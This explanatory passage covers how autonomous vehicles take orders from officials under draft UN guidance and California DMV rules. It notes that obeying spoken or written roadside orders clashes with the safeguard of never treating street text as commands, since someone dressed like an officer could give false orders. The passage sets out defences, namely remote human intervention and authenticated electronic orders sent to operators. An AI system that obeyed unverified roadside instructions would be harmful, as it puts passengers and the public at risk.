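Officials also give instructions to the vehicle itself. The draft UN guidance lists orders such as pulling over, giving way and avoiding a particular road, which may come through lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs. Obeying spoken or written orders conflicts with the safeguard of never treating words from the street as commands. A police officer's order has to be an exception, but a camera may not be able to tell an officer from someone in a similar jacket holding a sign. The draft allows manufacturers to use remote intervention,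 so an employee can speak to the person before the car does anything risky.

California also lets emergency officials direct autonomous vehicles without relying on the car's camera and microphone. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes electronic orders that these officials can send to an operator to close an area to its vehicles. The operator then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. An operator can check who sent an order more easily than a car can check who is giving it instructions at the roadside, and emergency crews do not have to stop each vehicle as it arrives.
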